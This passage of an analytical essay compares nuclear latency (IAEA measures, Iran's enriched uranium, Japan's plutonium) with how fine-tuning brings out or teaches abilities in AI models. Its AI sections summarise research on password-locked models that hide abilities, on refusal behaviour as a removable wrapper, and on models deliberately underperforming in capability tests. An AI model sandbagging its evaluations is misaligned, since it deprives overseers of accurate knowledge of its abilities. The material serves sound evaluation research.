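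Countries don't always take these steps in order. Levite and Dalton point out that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari in 1977, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but probably did not start stockpiling weapon components until the 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil prepared two test shafts and never acquired a weapon. A test site is therefore poor evidence of how close a country is to having a weapon, and even a successful test doesn't show that it has one ready to use.

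### What the IAEA's figures measure

IAEA inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from civilian uses, so they need to know how much missing material would matter. They use a unit called the *significant quantity*, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235 if the uranium is enriched to 20 percent or more, or 75 kilograms if it is less enriched.

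Moore (2025) complains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake a significant quantity for the minimum a bomb requires. The US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kilograms of plutonium, half the IAEA's. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. A country with slightly less than one significant quantity might still be able to make a bomb, and even ten significant quantities may be all that a country has towards one.

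The IAEA also estimates *conversion times*, meaning the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. This is a narrower sense of the term than the one used so far. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary lists these times alongside detection goals, the longest times inspectors should take to discover that a significant quantity has gone missing.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
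|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in other unirradiated forms, such as oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in fuel that has been in a reactor | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In the top two rows, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A country that had everything else ready could take highly enriched uranium from a declared store and finish the metal parts before a monthly inspection found it missing. Inspectors in Iran did much better than the goal because they visited its facilities almost daily until June 2025.

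The conversion times rest on the large assumption that a country already has all the factories it needs, has tested its processes, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time to move the material and assemble the device. The IAEA assumed that it could not rule out these capabilities in any country, whatever it knew about that country, and set the timing and frequency of its standard inspections accordingly.

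This is a sensible precaution for an inspectorate that has to arrive in time, but it isn't a finding about what any country has built. A commentator who reads "one to three weeks" in the table and says that a certain country is three weeks from a bomb has assumed that the country already has a working warhead that lacks only its core.

### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time has the opposite fault. It usually runs from a country's decision to break its commitments until it has produced one significant quantity of weapons-usable material. Levite and Dalton explain that they prefer this measure because fissile material is both a bottleneck and comparatively easy to observe and count. The table shows how little of the work of building a weapon it covers, and what the IAEA could establish about Iran at each step in May 2025.

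| Step | Breakout time | IAEA conversion time | Iran in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | Includes it | Includes it only if the uranium starts below 20 percent | 408.6 kg enriched up to 60 percent |
| Metal core | Leaves it out | Includes it | No uranium metal produced since February |
| Tested design and non-nuclear parts | Leaves them out | Assumes they are finished | Not verifiable since February 2021 |
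| Assembled device | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Outside the IAEA's inspections |
| Deliverable weapon | Leaves it out | Leaves it out | Outside the IAEA's inspections |

The estimate also depends on whether the country enriches openly or in secret. A secret attempt, which analysts call a "sneak-out", would probably take longer than expelling the inspectors and running every available centrifuge. Breakout time is measured from the decision to start, so, as with the estimates for Iraq, analysts can infer little from it about what a country has unless they also know whether the country has started.

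By 2025, breakout time had almost stopped being a useful measure for Iran. The IAEA classes all uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as material a country could use directly in a weapon. By that definition, Iran already had several significant quantities, so its breakout time was zero. Analysts who required 90 percent enrichment calculated a short breakout time instead. Neither result helped them judge how long Iran would need to build a warhead, or whether it was working on one.

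### Iran before the strikes

The best evidence about Iran's uranium is the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, issued on 31 May 2025. It estimated that on 17 May Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, in the form of gas, which was 133.8 kilograms more than in February. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 245 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities. The underground plant at Fordow alone was producing over 34 kilograms of this enriched uranium a month, enough for another significant quantity roughly every five weeks. By 13 June the stock had reached 440.9 kilograms, according to Daily Sabah's *UN watchdog urges Iran to allow overdue uranium verification*.

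These claims about material rest on measurement. The IAEA verified the uranium enriched to 60 percent as it came out of the plants, and only a small part of its figure for the total enriched stock relied on Iran's estimates. The agency called the build-up a serious concern because no other country without nuclear weapons was producing such material.

Inspectors had much less to report about the later steps. Equipment for making uranium metal was ready at Isfahan, but Iran had put no nuclear material into it. Inspectors had not been able to check for work on weapon design since February 2021, when Iran stopped carrying out the 2015 nuclear agreement, which the United States had left in 2018. Because nobody had been allowed to search, the lack of findings about a warhead doesn't lower the probability of a bomb as a clean search would have.

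On the same day, the IAEA published a second report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In it, the agency assessed that three locations had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had still not credibly explained the nuclear material there. These findings about past conduct are a good reason to doubt Iran's assurances, but much weaker evidence that Iran had resumed weapons work twenty years later.

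On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that American intelligence agencies still assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. These claims are compatible because the first is about a weapon, the second about a decision and the third about material.

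Iran also denied having made the decision. In a statement that Fortune (2025) quoted on 31 May, it cited Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons and claimed a legal right to enrich uranium. Iranian officials were more open about having the means. Levite and Dalton quote Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who in 2024 compared a bomb to a car and said Iran had made the gearbox and the engine, but each for its own purpose. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, used the phrase "a threshold nuclear weapon state" to mean that Iran was close to becoming a nuclear weapon state, but a listener could easily think he meant it already was one.

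Israel responded to the IAEA's figures by saying that enrichment to this level had "no civilian justification whatsoever" and that the programme's purpose was not peaceful (Euronews, 2025). On 13 June, as Israeli aircraft attacked Iran, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu justified the strikes by saying that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken unprecedented steps to turn it into weapons, and could have a weapon within a year, or even a few months, unless someone stopped it.

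Even Israel did not claim that Iran had a bomb. The figure of nine agrees reasonably well with the IAEA's measurements. The forecast of months is a claim about capacity and implies that Iran had no weapon yet. Iran had for some time been able to produce material for a bomb, so the argument for attacking that week depended mostly on the alleged steps towards a weapon. The claim about those steps was also the hardest for outsiders to check.

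A week later President Donald Trump said that Gabbard was wrong. She then wrote that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks to months" if it decided to finalise the assembly. She had changed the subject from what Iran was doing to what it could do, but her statement sounded like a retraction. A reader who missed the change might have thought that American agencies had discovered a bomb programme since March.

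### What inspectors have known since

The attacks, which the United States joined, lasted until 24 June. For safety reasons, the IAEA (2025) stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and Iran has since kept inspectors away from the sites that were hit. In 2025 Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. They could have destroyed the plants but not the uranium, which Iran could have moved. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second war against Iran and hit nuclear sites again. Three months into that war, Shafaq News relayed a Reuters report that the IAEA's overall assessment had hardly changed.

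In several statements in the autumn of 2026, the International Atomic Energy Agency described how little it could see of Iran's nuclear programme. In September its board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for not complying with its obligations. In October its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that there was no sign of work to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. He added that satellite pictures were no substitute for inspections, as RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports. Inspectors have never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the first strikes.

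On 13 November the IAEA reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors could not verify the location or state of the 440.9 kilograms, or of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Five days after the report, Grossi said that he could not confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful. Both statements were about missing evidence, and the IAEA did not conclude that any material had been diverted. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that Iran has long denied seeking a bomb.

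The evidence about whether Iran has decided to build a weapon is also out of date. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper, reports that the first strikes of the 2026 war killed Khamenei. The American assessment of March 2025 was about what he had authorised, and he had issued the religious decree. Analysts therefore need new evidence about whoever now makes that decision.

Iran says it won't readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ends for good and the United States meets its conditions. A government that expects more air strikes has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it is making a weapon, so the refusal is weak evidence of possession, much as Saddam's obstruction was. The refusal is still dangerous because other countries would now take longer to notice if Iran started to build a weapon.

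### Where the line falls

The law doesn't settle how close a country may come to having a nuclear weapon. Countries without nuclear weapons promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty doesn't define those words. It also lets a country withdraw with 90 days' notice. Levite and Dalton argue that states accepted these terms partly because they could keep the option of building a bomb.

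They draw their own line at finished but unassembled parts. Israel is their early example. By 1968, American intelligence agencies thought it could have nuclear weapons simply by connecting the "last wires". Pakistan made weapons in the early 1990s but reportedly kept the cores, warheads and delivery vehicles apart.

This seems a sensible place for the line, because the little work that remains is very unlikely to fail. As far as anyone has shown, Iran had not reached it in May 2025. Its uranium was in gas form, it had no known metal core, and inspectors knew nothing about its warhead effort.

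Where the threshold begins is less clear. Levite and Dalton's limit of three to six months measures only a state's capability, but they also say that every threshold state intends to reach the threshold, plans how to go further quickly, and has some idea of how to profit from its position. A country could meet the time limit without having any of these aims. Anyone who calls a country a threshold state is therefore judging its motives as well as how close it is to a weapon, and a listener may not realise this.

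Estimates of how close a state is to a nuclear weapon depend on who makes them. Foreign experts usually come from countries that built their own weapons decades ago, and they may expect others to be as careful as their predecessors were. Scientists inside a programme may promise their leaders faster progress than is possible, as Iraqi scientists did with Saddam Hussein.

Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, thinks that latency matters, but in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* (2024) he calls the concept "slippery" because latency is a matter of degree and, as Sagan also complains, present almost everywhere. He traces the problem to an American government report of 1946, which recognised that any country could seize the nuclear plants on its own soil. He still distinguishes countries by how close they are to a weapon, and in 2024 he thought Iran was disturbingly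 close and Germany was not particularly close.

Latency is a matter of degree, so there is no natural boundary between a country four months from a bomb and one eight months away. The end of the process is clearer, because a country either has a finished core or doesn't, even when outsiders can't find out which.

### Deterrence without a weapon

Part of the temptation to count capacity as possession comes from the fact that capacity can have some of the same effects. Fuhrmann, in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, names three mechanisms by which a country without a bomb might deter an attack:

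- *proliferation*: an attack would drive the country to build a bomb;
- *delayed attack*: the country could build a bomb after the attack and then use it against the attacker;
- *doubt*: the attacker can't be sure that the country doesn't have a bomb already.

Among the ways nuclear capacity can deter an attack, only doubt requires anyone to suspect that the country is already armed. A threat to build a bomb makes sense only from a country that hasn't built one. In 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that an attack would force Yugoslavia to start producing an atomic bomb, and that other countries could prevent this by leaving it in peace. A government that took him seriously would have been more cautious *because* it believed that Yugoslavia had no bomb. So even if a country's nuclear capacity deters its enemies, that isn't evidence that it has a weapon.

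Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, says that latent nuclear deterrence is most likely to work when a country can make fissile material, can reassure others that it isn't set on building a bomb, and has enough at stake for its threats to be believable. Iran could make the material and had a great deal at stake, but could not reassure Israel or the United States.

Ford thought in December 2024 that Iran's closeness to a bomb had helped to deter President Joe Biden, who opposed an Israeli strike on its nuclear sites. Six months later Israel attacked and Biden's successor, Donald Trump, joined in, both partly because Iran was so close to a bomb. Levite and Dalton think that Iran's leaders may reasonably conclude that stopping short of a bomb left them vulnerable, especially when they compare themselves with North Korea. That conclusion would illustrate the objection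 that treating capacity as possession gives a country a reason to acquire the weapon.

### Why hardly anyone says that Japan has the bomb

Japan could also build a nuclear weapon quickly. Levite and Dalton note that it has been able to separate plutonium from used fuel since the 1970s, and they estimate that it could probably develop weapons within months. Ford mentions its "tons of separated plutonium" and its increasingly advanced long-range missiles. Much of the plutonium is in Britain and France, but a single tonne is 125 significant quantities, compared with about ten in Iran's entire stock of 60 percent uranium. Plutonium oxide and highly enriched uranium oxide both have a conversion time of one to three weeks.

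Japan has had the capacity to build a nuclear weapon for decades. Yet according to Fuhrmann, few if any foreign observers believe that Japan, Germany or the Netherlands even has a weapons programme. People who described Iran as all but a nuclear power must therefore have been relying on something other than its capacity to build a weapon.

Japan and Iran are judged differently partly because of their conduct. Japan's plutonium has a declared civilian use as reactor fuel, while Levite and Dalton see no plausible civilian purpose for Iran's 60 percent uranium. Japan gives inspectors the wider access that Iran withdrew in 2021, and the IAEA has concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It has not reached that conclusion about Iran, which concealed nuclear work for years.

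Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent is evidence mainly of what Iran wanted. It is strong evidence against a purely civilian programme, because a country that only wants electricity is unlikely to enrich that far. It does much less to show whether Iran was building a bomb or keeping the option of one, since a country doing either might well enrich to that level.

Ariel Levite, a former senior official at the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, argues that analysts have often overlooked the possibility that a country wants only the option of building nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (2019), he asks why so few of the states suspected of seeking nuclear weapons ever got them. His answer is partly that the estimates were alarmist. Analysts saw activity that looked like a weapons programme in states with little or no real desire for weapons, and inferred an intention to build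 them without seriously considering other motives.

Some countries used their work on nuclear weapons to bargain with the United States. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained American help with civilian nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection. Italy drew American attention to its joint weapons project with France and Germany and later gained a role in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements. An analyst who looked only at the laboratory work would have had trouble telling these bargaining positions from a determined effort to get a bomb.

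Levite's explanation can't cover every case. Iraq badly wanted a bomb before 1991, but war and inspections stopped it. Levite's argument does apply to Iran, however. If Iran was accumulating uranium for leverage, those who inferred a decision to build a bomb were wrong about its intentions. Its leaders may also have failed to see how much their bargaining position looked like preparation for a weapon.

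Trust explains much of the remaining difference. Ford says openly that it matters who has the capacity. He worries about Iran partly because its government has destabilised the Middle East, and he thinks Japan's latency might usefully discourage China. This can be a good reason to take precautions against Iran and not against Japan, since an Iranian bomb might do more harm. But while a government's character affects the chance that it will build a bomb and the damage if it does, it does not make the capacity to build one the same as having one.

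Trust can also lead analysts to underestimate a risk. Levite and Dalton find little public evidence that Japan plans to build a nuclear weapon, but they note that it is reviewing its long-standing principles against nuclear arms. If Japan decided to build one, it would start with more plutonium than Iran had uranium, and foreign analysts would have spent decades not expecting it to.

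## Fine-tuning: bringing out an ability or teaching it

A government that turns enriched uranium into a bomb has to cast metal and build a warhead, which inspectors with access could see. Fine-tuning an AI model leaves much less to observe. A model may fail at a task, then succeed after a developer briefly trains it on a few examples. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had, or taught it one it lacked. In either case, its score might rise from 5 percent to 80 percent.

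Harding and Sharadin treat a model with new parameters as a new model, so on their view success after fine-tuning doesn't show that the original model had the ability. But it still matters how far the original was from having it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *elicitation*, which brings out an ability a model already contains, from *teaching*, which gives it a new one. People with few resources may be able to elicit an ability, whereas teaching one takes more information.

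When a model learns quickly during fine-tuning, that is the obvious sign that the training brought out an ability it already had. The strength of this sign depends on how much more often models learn quickly when they already have the ability than when they don't. The same comparison determined how far an enrichment plant is evidence of a bomb.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in models so that they could be sure the abilities were there. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to recover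 the hidden performance without the password.

They count a model as having a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, and they exclude prompts that supply the capability. For example, a prompt may ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. This rule is stricter than Harding and Sharadin's definition, which appeared to credit a model with an ability it showed only when the prompt included a manual. The locked models still count as having their capabilities under this rule, because a password teaches them nothing about code or mathematics.

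On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Demonstrations of one kind of problem usually unlocked performance on other kinds too, sometimes even when each kind had its own password. The models seem to have learned a general rule to answer correctly, which then applied to all their hidden abilities.

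The one exception to this spread was fine-tuning on a subject that the researchers had never locked, which did little to unlock the locked ones.

These abilities may have been unusually easy to recover. In most of the experiments, the researchers had first trained the strong performance into the model and then added the lock, so the ability was probably easier to bring out than one that arose by itself. They checked this with much smaller models, locking some of them from the start of training. The ones locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many. The lock was also a simple rule, and nobody had designed the models to resist fine-tuning.

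Prompting is less dependable than fine-tuning for recovering a hidden ability. In experiments reported in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), prompting revealed models' hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a coding task.

These results show only that one demonstration may be enough to bring out an ability a model already has. To infer that a model already had the ability from the fact that one demonstration was enough, a tester also needs to know how models that never had it respond to one demonstration.

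### How quickly a model relearns

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines whether fine-tuning that seems to remove an ability actually removes it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model to count letters in a string, nearly always the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get every answer right by counting *a* as before and adding one. When the researchers changed the parameters only slightly at each training step, the model did roughly that. They could still read the count of *a* from its internal signals, and after they deleted just 5 to 15 of its processing units, it began to do better at its original task again.

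Jain and colleagues call such a thin addition a *wrapper*. They found that larger training steps could also alter the underlying computation, so fine-tuning doesn't always leave old abilities intact.

A second experiment used models that write short children's stories. The researchers trained some models on stories that included plot twists, then fine-tuned them in various ways to stop writing twists. They trained a comparison model on stories without twists. Finally, they trained all the models to write twists. The table gives the percentage of stories with a twist for the comparison model and for the two versions that started from the same score.

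| Training steps | Twists trained out, version 1 | Twists trained out, version 2 | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30 | 56 | 44 | 31 |
| 300 | 69 | 81 | 44 |
| 3,000 | 75 | 81 | 81 |

A tester who looked only at the first and last rows could not have told which models had written twists before. The difference shows up in the middle rows, where those models learned faster. (The other four versions were still putting twists in 31 to 69 percent of their stories at the start, so fine-tuning had not even hidden the ability well.)

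The percentages are weak evidence. Nearly all the figures in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the gap between 44 and 31 percent after 30 steps is a difference of two stories. The models' losses are stronger evidence because they are a more sensitive measure of how well the models predict the text of such stories. The models that had once written twists reached a low loss within 30 to 300 steps, and the comparison models never got that low.

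Wrappers matter for safety because a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests may be one. Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model on a seemingly unrelated task can accidentally remove such a wrapper. A company could therefore make a model more dangerous without meaning to when it fine-tunes the model for some ordinary purpose, whereas a state doesn't build a nuclear weapon without deciding to.

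An ability can also be hidden while a model is still learning. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. At first the models drew something closer to one of the familiar types, but later in training their output shifted quite suddenly towards the right picture. The researchers could produce the right picture substantially earlier in training by adjusting a model's internal signals directly than by prompting it in the ordinary way.

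The pictures were tiny and varied in only a few ways, so Park and colleagues only hypothesize that the finding extends to larger models. If they are right, a sudden jump in a test score may mark when prompts began to elicit an ability that had formed some time earlier. Before the jump, an ordinary user would not be able to elicit the ability, but someone who had the parameters and knew which signals to change might.

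### Counting the information that training adds

Harding and Sharadin suggested that the computing power needed to bring out an ability might measure how hard it was to reach. Donoway and colleagues measure information instead. They begin with the model's *loss* on an example, which falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. In bits, the loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 1 bit, and one that gives it 93 percent has a loss of about 0.1 bits.

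Their measure is called *excess description length*, and a tester can calculate it from records of an ordinary training run:

1. Record the model's loss on each example *before* it trains on that example, and add up the losses.
2. After training, find the average loss on new examples of the same kind, and multiply it by the number of training examples.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

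In symbols, with *n* training examples, losses ℓ<sub>1</sub> to ℓ<sub>n</sub> and a final test loss *L*, it is

(ℓ<sub>1</sub> + ℓ<sub>2</sub> + … + ℓ<sub>n</sub>) − *nL*.

The name comes from a thought experiment about sending a message. Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and have agreed how to train it. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an answer takes few bits if the model assigns it a high probability and many if it assigns a low one. After each answer, they both train their copies on it. By the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, and the losses added up in step 1 give the length of her message. Step 2 gives the length of a message containing the same number of *new* answers, coded with the trained model. The difference is the information in her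 original message that the model learned and can use on new questions.

Two invented models show the contrast. Both start with a loss of 1.0 bits and finish with a test loss of 0.1 bits. The first trains on four examples, on which its losses are 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits. The second needs a thousand examples, on which its losses average 0.6 bits.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4 | 1,000 |
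| Total loss before training on each | 1.8 bits | 600 bits |
| Examples × final test loss | 0.4 bits | 100 bits |
| Excess description length | 1.4 bits | 500 bits |

The second model had to absorb more than 350 times as much information to reach the same performance, as one would expect if only the first already had nearly everything it needed.

Using more examples doesn't by itself change the result. If the first model trained on another 996 examples with a loss of 0.1 bits on each, the figures in the second and third rows would both rise by 99.6 bits, and the difference would still be 1.4 bits. Memorising examples doesn't inflate the result either. If a coin toss decides each answer, a sensible model has a loss of 1 bit on every example both before and after training, so the result is zero on average.

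A bit or two of information could bring out a whole skill, because it only has to select among things the model can already do. Donoway and colleagues explain this with the question "What is 2 + 2?" A model might reply "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", because the question doesn't specify the kind of reply wanted. After one example of the right kind, the model can answer thousands of similar questions, because it could already add.

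Teaching takes longer partly because a new skill often has many parts. Suppose a task depends on 50 facts and each example reveals one at random. It takes about 225 examples on average for every fact to appear at least once, because later examples increasingly repeat facts the model has already seen. The model keeps failing many new questions until it has seen most of the facts.

The two kinds of learning therefore also differ in how the amount the model absorbs per example changes as the training set grows. In elicitation, this amount falls from the start. The first invented model absorbed 0.35 bits per example from four examples, but would average only 0.1 bits over fourteen. In teaching, the amount may rise for a while. Suppose the second model's losses on its first hundred examples averaged 1.0 bits and its loss on new questions had fallen only to 0.95 bits. It would have absorbed 0.05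 bits per example by then, compared with 0.5 bits after a thousand.

### How the measure can mislead

Fine-tuning partly teaches a model how to format its answers. If a marking program accepts only replies such as "The answer is 12", a model that writes "12" will score zero. A few examples teach it the right format, and its score jumps. A tester might wrongly think it had just learned arithmetic.

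The format can also mislead a tester who uses excess description length. A model that has to learn arithmetic will usually pick up the format first, because the format is simple. The information it absorbs per example starts high and then falls, as it does in elicitation. It may rise again once the model starts to learn the arithmetic, but a tester who stops before then will conclude that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer, here the number 12, or putting all answers into a standard form first.

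Averages can also hide a dangerous skill. If training teaches a rule that saves 1 bit on only one question in a hundred, the average improvement is about 0.01 bits per question. A low total over a broad set of chemistry questions could therefore hide a newly taught ability in the few that matter most, so a tester worried about those should measure them separately.

The result depends on the training method as well as the model. Changing the learning rate or stopping point can change the result, so comparisons have to use the same method throughout. With only a few examples, the result also varies by chance, and Donoway and colleagues advise reporting by how much. They state that the measure does not show how a model improved. A model that has found a shortcut can absorb as much information as one that has understood the subject, provided the shortcut also works on the test questions.

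There is no number of bits at which elicitation becomes teaching. Lewis's repair gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the original model had everything it needed to contribute, while excess description length shows roughly how much was missing. Excess description length is probably more useful than Lewis's answer for judging how close a model is to having a capability, and it is much better than Broad's orders of dispositions, which count the steps that remain.

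### What the experiments found

Donoway and colleagues summarise a companion study that tested these predictions on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using models from several families with 1 to 14 billion parameters. As the researchers added examples, the information absorbed per word fragment fell steadily when they were eliciting an ability, but rose at first when they were teaching one. Shuffling the answers brought excess description length close to zero, as it should if the measure ignores memorisation.

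In the most useful experiment, the researchers first taught a model multiplication in operator notation, then gave it a related task that had previously shown the signs of teaching. The task now showed the signs of elicitation, and the information required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different models or tasks, because the researchers themselves supplied the ability that made the difference. It also provides the half of the comparison missing from Greenblatt and colleagues' password experiments.

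*Bits That Count* (2026), apparently the full account of this work, uses the same measure and extends the tests to science questions, reading comprehension and following instructions. It reports that in many cases a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to perform comparably took orders of magnitude more information.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits the amount of information in another way, by letting training change only a few parameters. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, 100 of them can hold at most 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text. That is too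 little to hold a course in mathematics, so most of what the improved model used must have been there already. But "up to half" describes the best cases, and some of the gap may have been due to format.

These results make it reasonable to treat improvement after very little fine-tuning as good evidence that a model already had most of an ability. They are weaker evidence about any particular dangerous capability. Multiplication is easy to teach and grade, but planning a break-in to a company's network requires many skills, and a model may have some and lack others. Fine-tuning might well bring out some of these skills and teach others. The models in the companion study were also small compared with the leading systems of 2026.

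### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

The models discussed so far learned from demonstrations. In *reinforcement learning*, a model instead makes its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use it heavily to improve models' reasoning in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new reasoning abilities or mainly makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

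The case for reliability begins with the fact that a model can't learn from a success it never has. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this when they tried to unlock their models without good demonstrations. In one method, a model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated the process up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain errors. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at it, because the locked model produced too few right answers to learn from. Models that began by choosing words at random never improved.

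Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 0.5 percent of attempts, and in 60 percent after reinforcement learning. The original model already had a chance of over 99 percent of solving the problem at least once in a thousand attempts, but if each model is tested with only one attempt, the improvement can look like a new ability. Yue and colleagues made this kind of comparison in 2025 and found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. The researchers concluded that the training had mostly made existing reasoning more reliable.

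Critics have replied that longer or more varied training might enable a model to solve problems that the original practically never would. They also point out that a right answer doesn't show that the reasoning was right. If a problem has a short numerical answer, the original model may guess it in hundreds of attempts and so seem more capable than it is.

Success in some number of attempts can't be the whole test of an ability, because the random program that Harding and Sharadin imagined would eventually solve every problem. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* avoids this by limiting the test to what a model can reach in a practical number of attempts, and what counts as practical depends on the user's circumstances. Two hundred attempts at a mathematics problem may take little effort if a program can check the answers, but an intruder who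 needed that many to break into a guarded network would probably be detected long before the last one.

People on both sides may be partly right, because making a model more reliable at the parts of a task can produce an ability to do the whole. If an attack has ten steps and a model succeeds at each one half the time, it will complete all ten in about one attempt in a thousand. If training raises its success rate at each step to 90 percent, it will complete them about 35 percent of the time. The training has taught the model no new step, but for practical purposes it has given the model the ability to carry out the attack.

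There is a similar debate about post-training, which is all the training after the first, large round. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* favours the view that post-training brings out what a model already has, though it rejects the stronger claim that only the model's style changes. It also gives the main counterargument, that the very large fine-tuning datasets behind early open models suggest developers were teaching specific skills. The size of a dataset is weak evidence for this, because the models may have needed far fewer examples than the developers used. In most of the password experiments, a model trained on hundreds of demonstrations did little better than one trained on a handful.

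Excess description length can't yet settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because Donoway and colleagues developed it for models that learn from examples with known answers. They leave extending it to other methods for later work.

### When fine-tuning fails to produce the ability

Testers often have to interpret the opposite result, where a model still can't do a dangerous task after being fine-tuned on it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to look for a dangerous ability. One is to prompt a *helpful-only* model, a version that the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. This is convenient because testers can use the same version for many different tests. The other is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

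A failure after fine-tuning is usually stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a failure after prompting alone, since the testers have also looked for abilities that a little training would bring out. How strong the evidence is depends on how often fine-tuning brings out an ability the model does have. Researchers can measure that with password-locked models, at least for abilities hidden in this way.

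The quality of the demonstrations mattered a great deal. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on a mediocre model's answers, many of which were wrong, the locked models did better than that model but often fell well short of their hidden ability. Adding more of the same demonstrations didn't close the gap. The researchers thought this weakened a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the new model had abilities that the old one lacked, those demonstrations might not have fully brought them out.

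This problem will grow if models surpass their testers' knowledge of a subject, because nobody will be able to write good enough demonstrations. Testers can use reinforcement learning as long as they can recognise a good answer, but it works only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model deliberately underperformed every time, testers would have no good answers to reward.

The same difficulty limits attackers. Training on a single demonstration takes almost no compute, but for some dangerous tasks only an expert could write the demonstration, and an attacker who had such an expert might not need the model. A small excess description length means that a model needs little information to acquire an ability. How soon an attacker could bring out that ability also depends on whether they could get the right examples and would recognise them.

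## Prompts, tools and computing budget in tests of AI models

Testers can raise a model's score by fine-tuning its parameters, but they can also leave the parameters unchanged and reword the instructions, allow more attempts, add tools or let the model work for longer. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between how well a model performed in a test and how well the same model would perform with a better effort from the testers.

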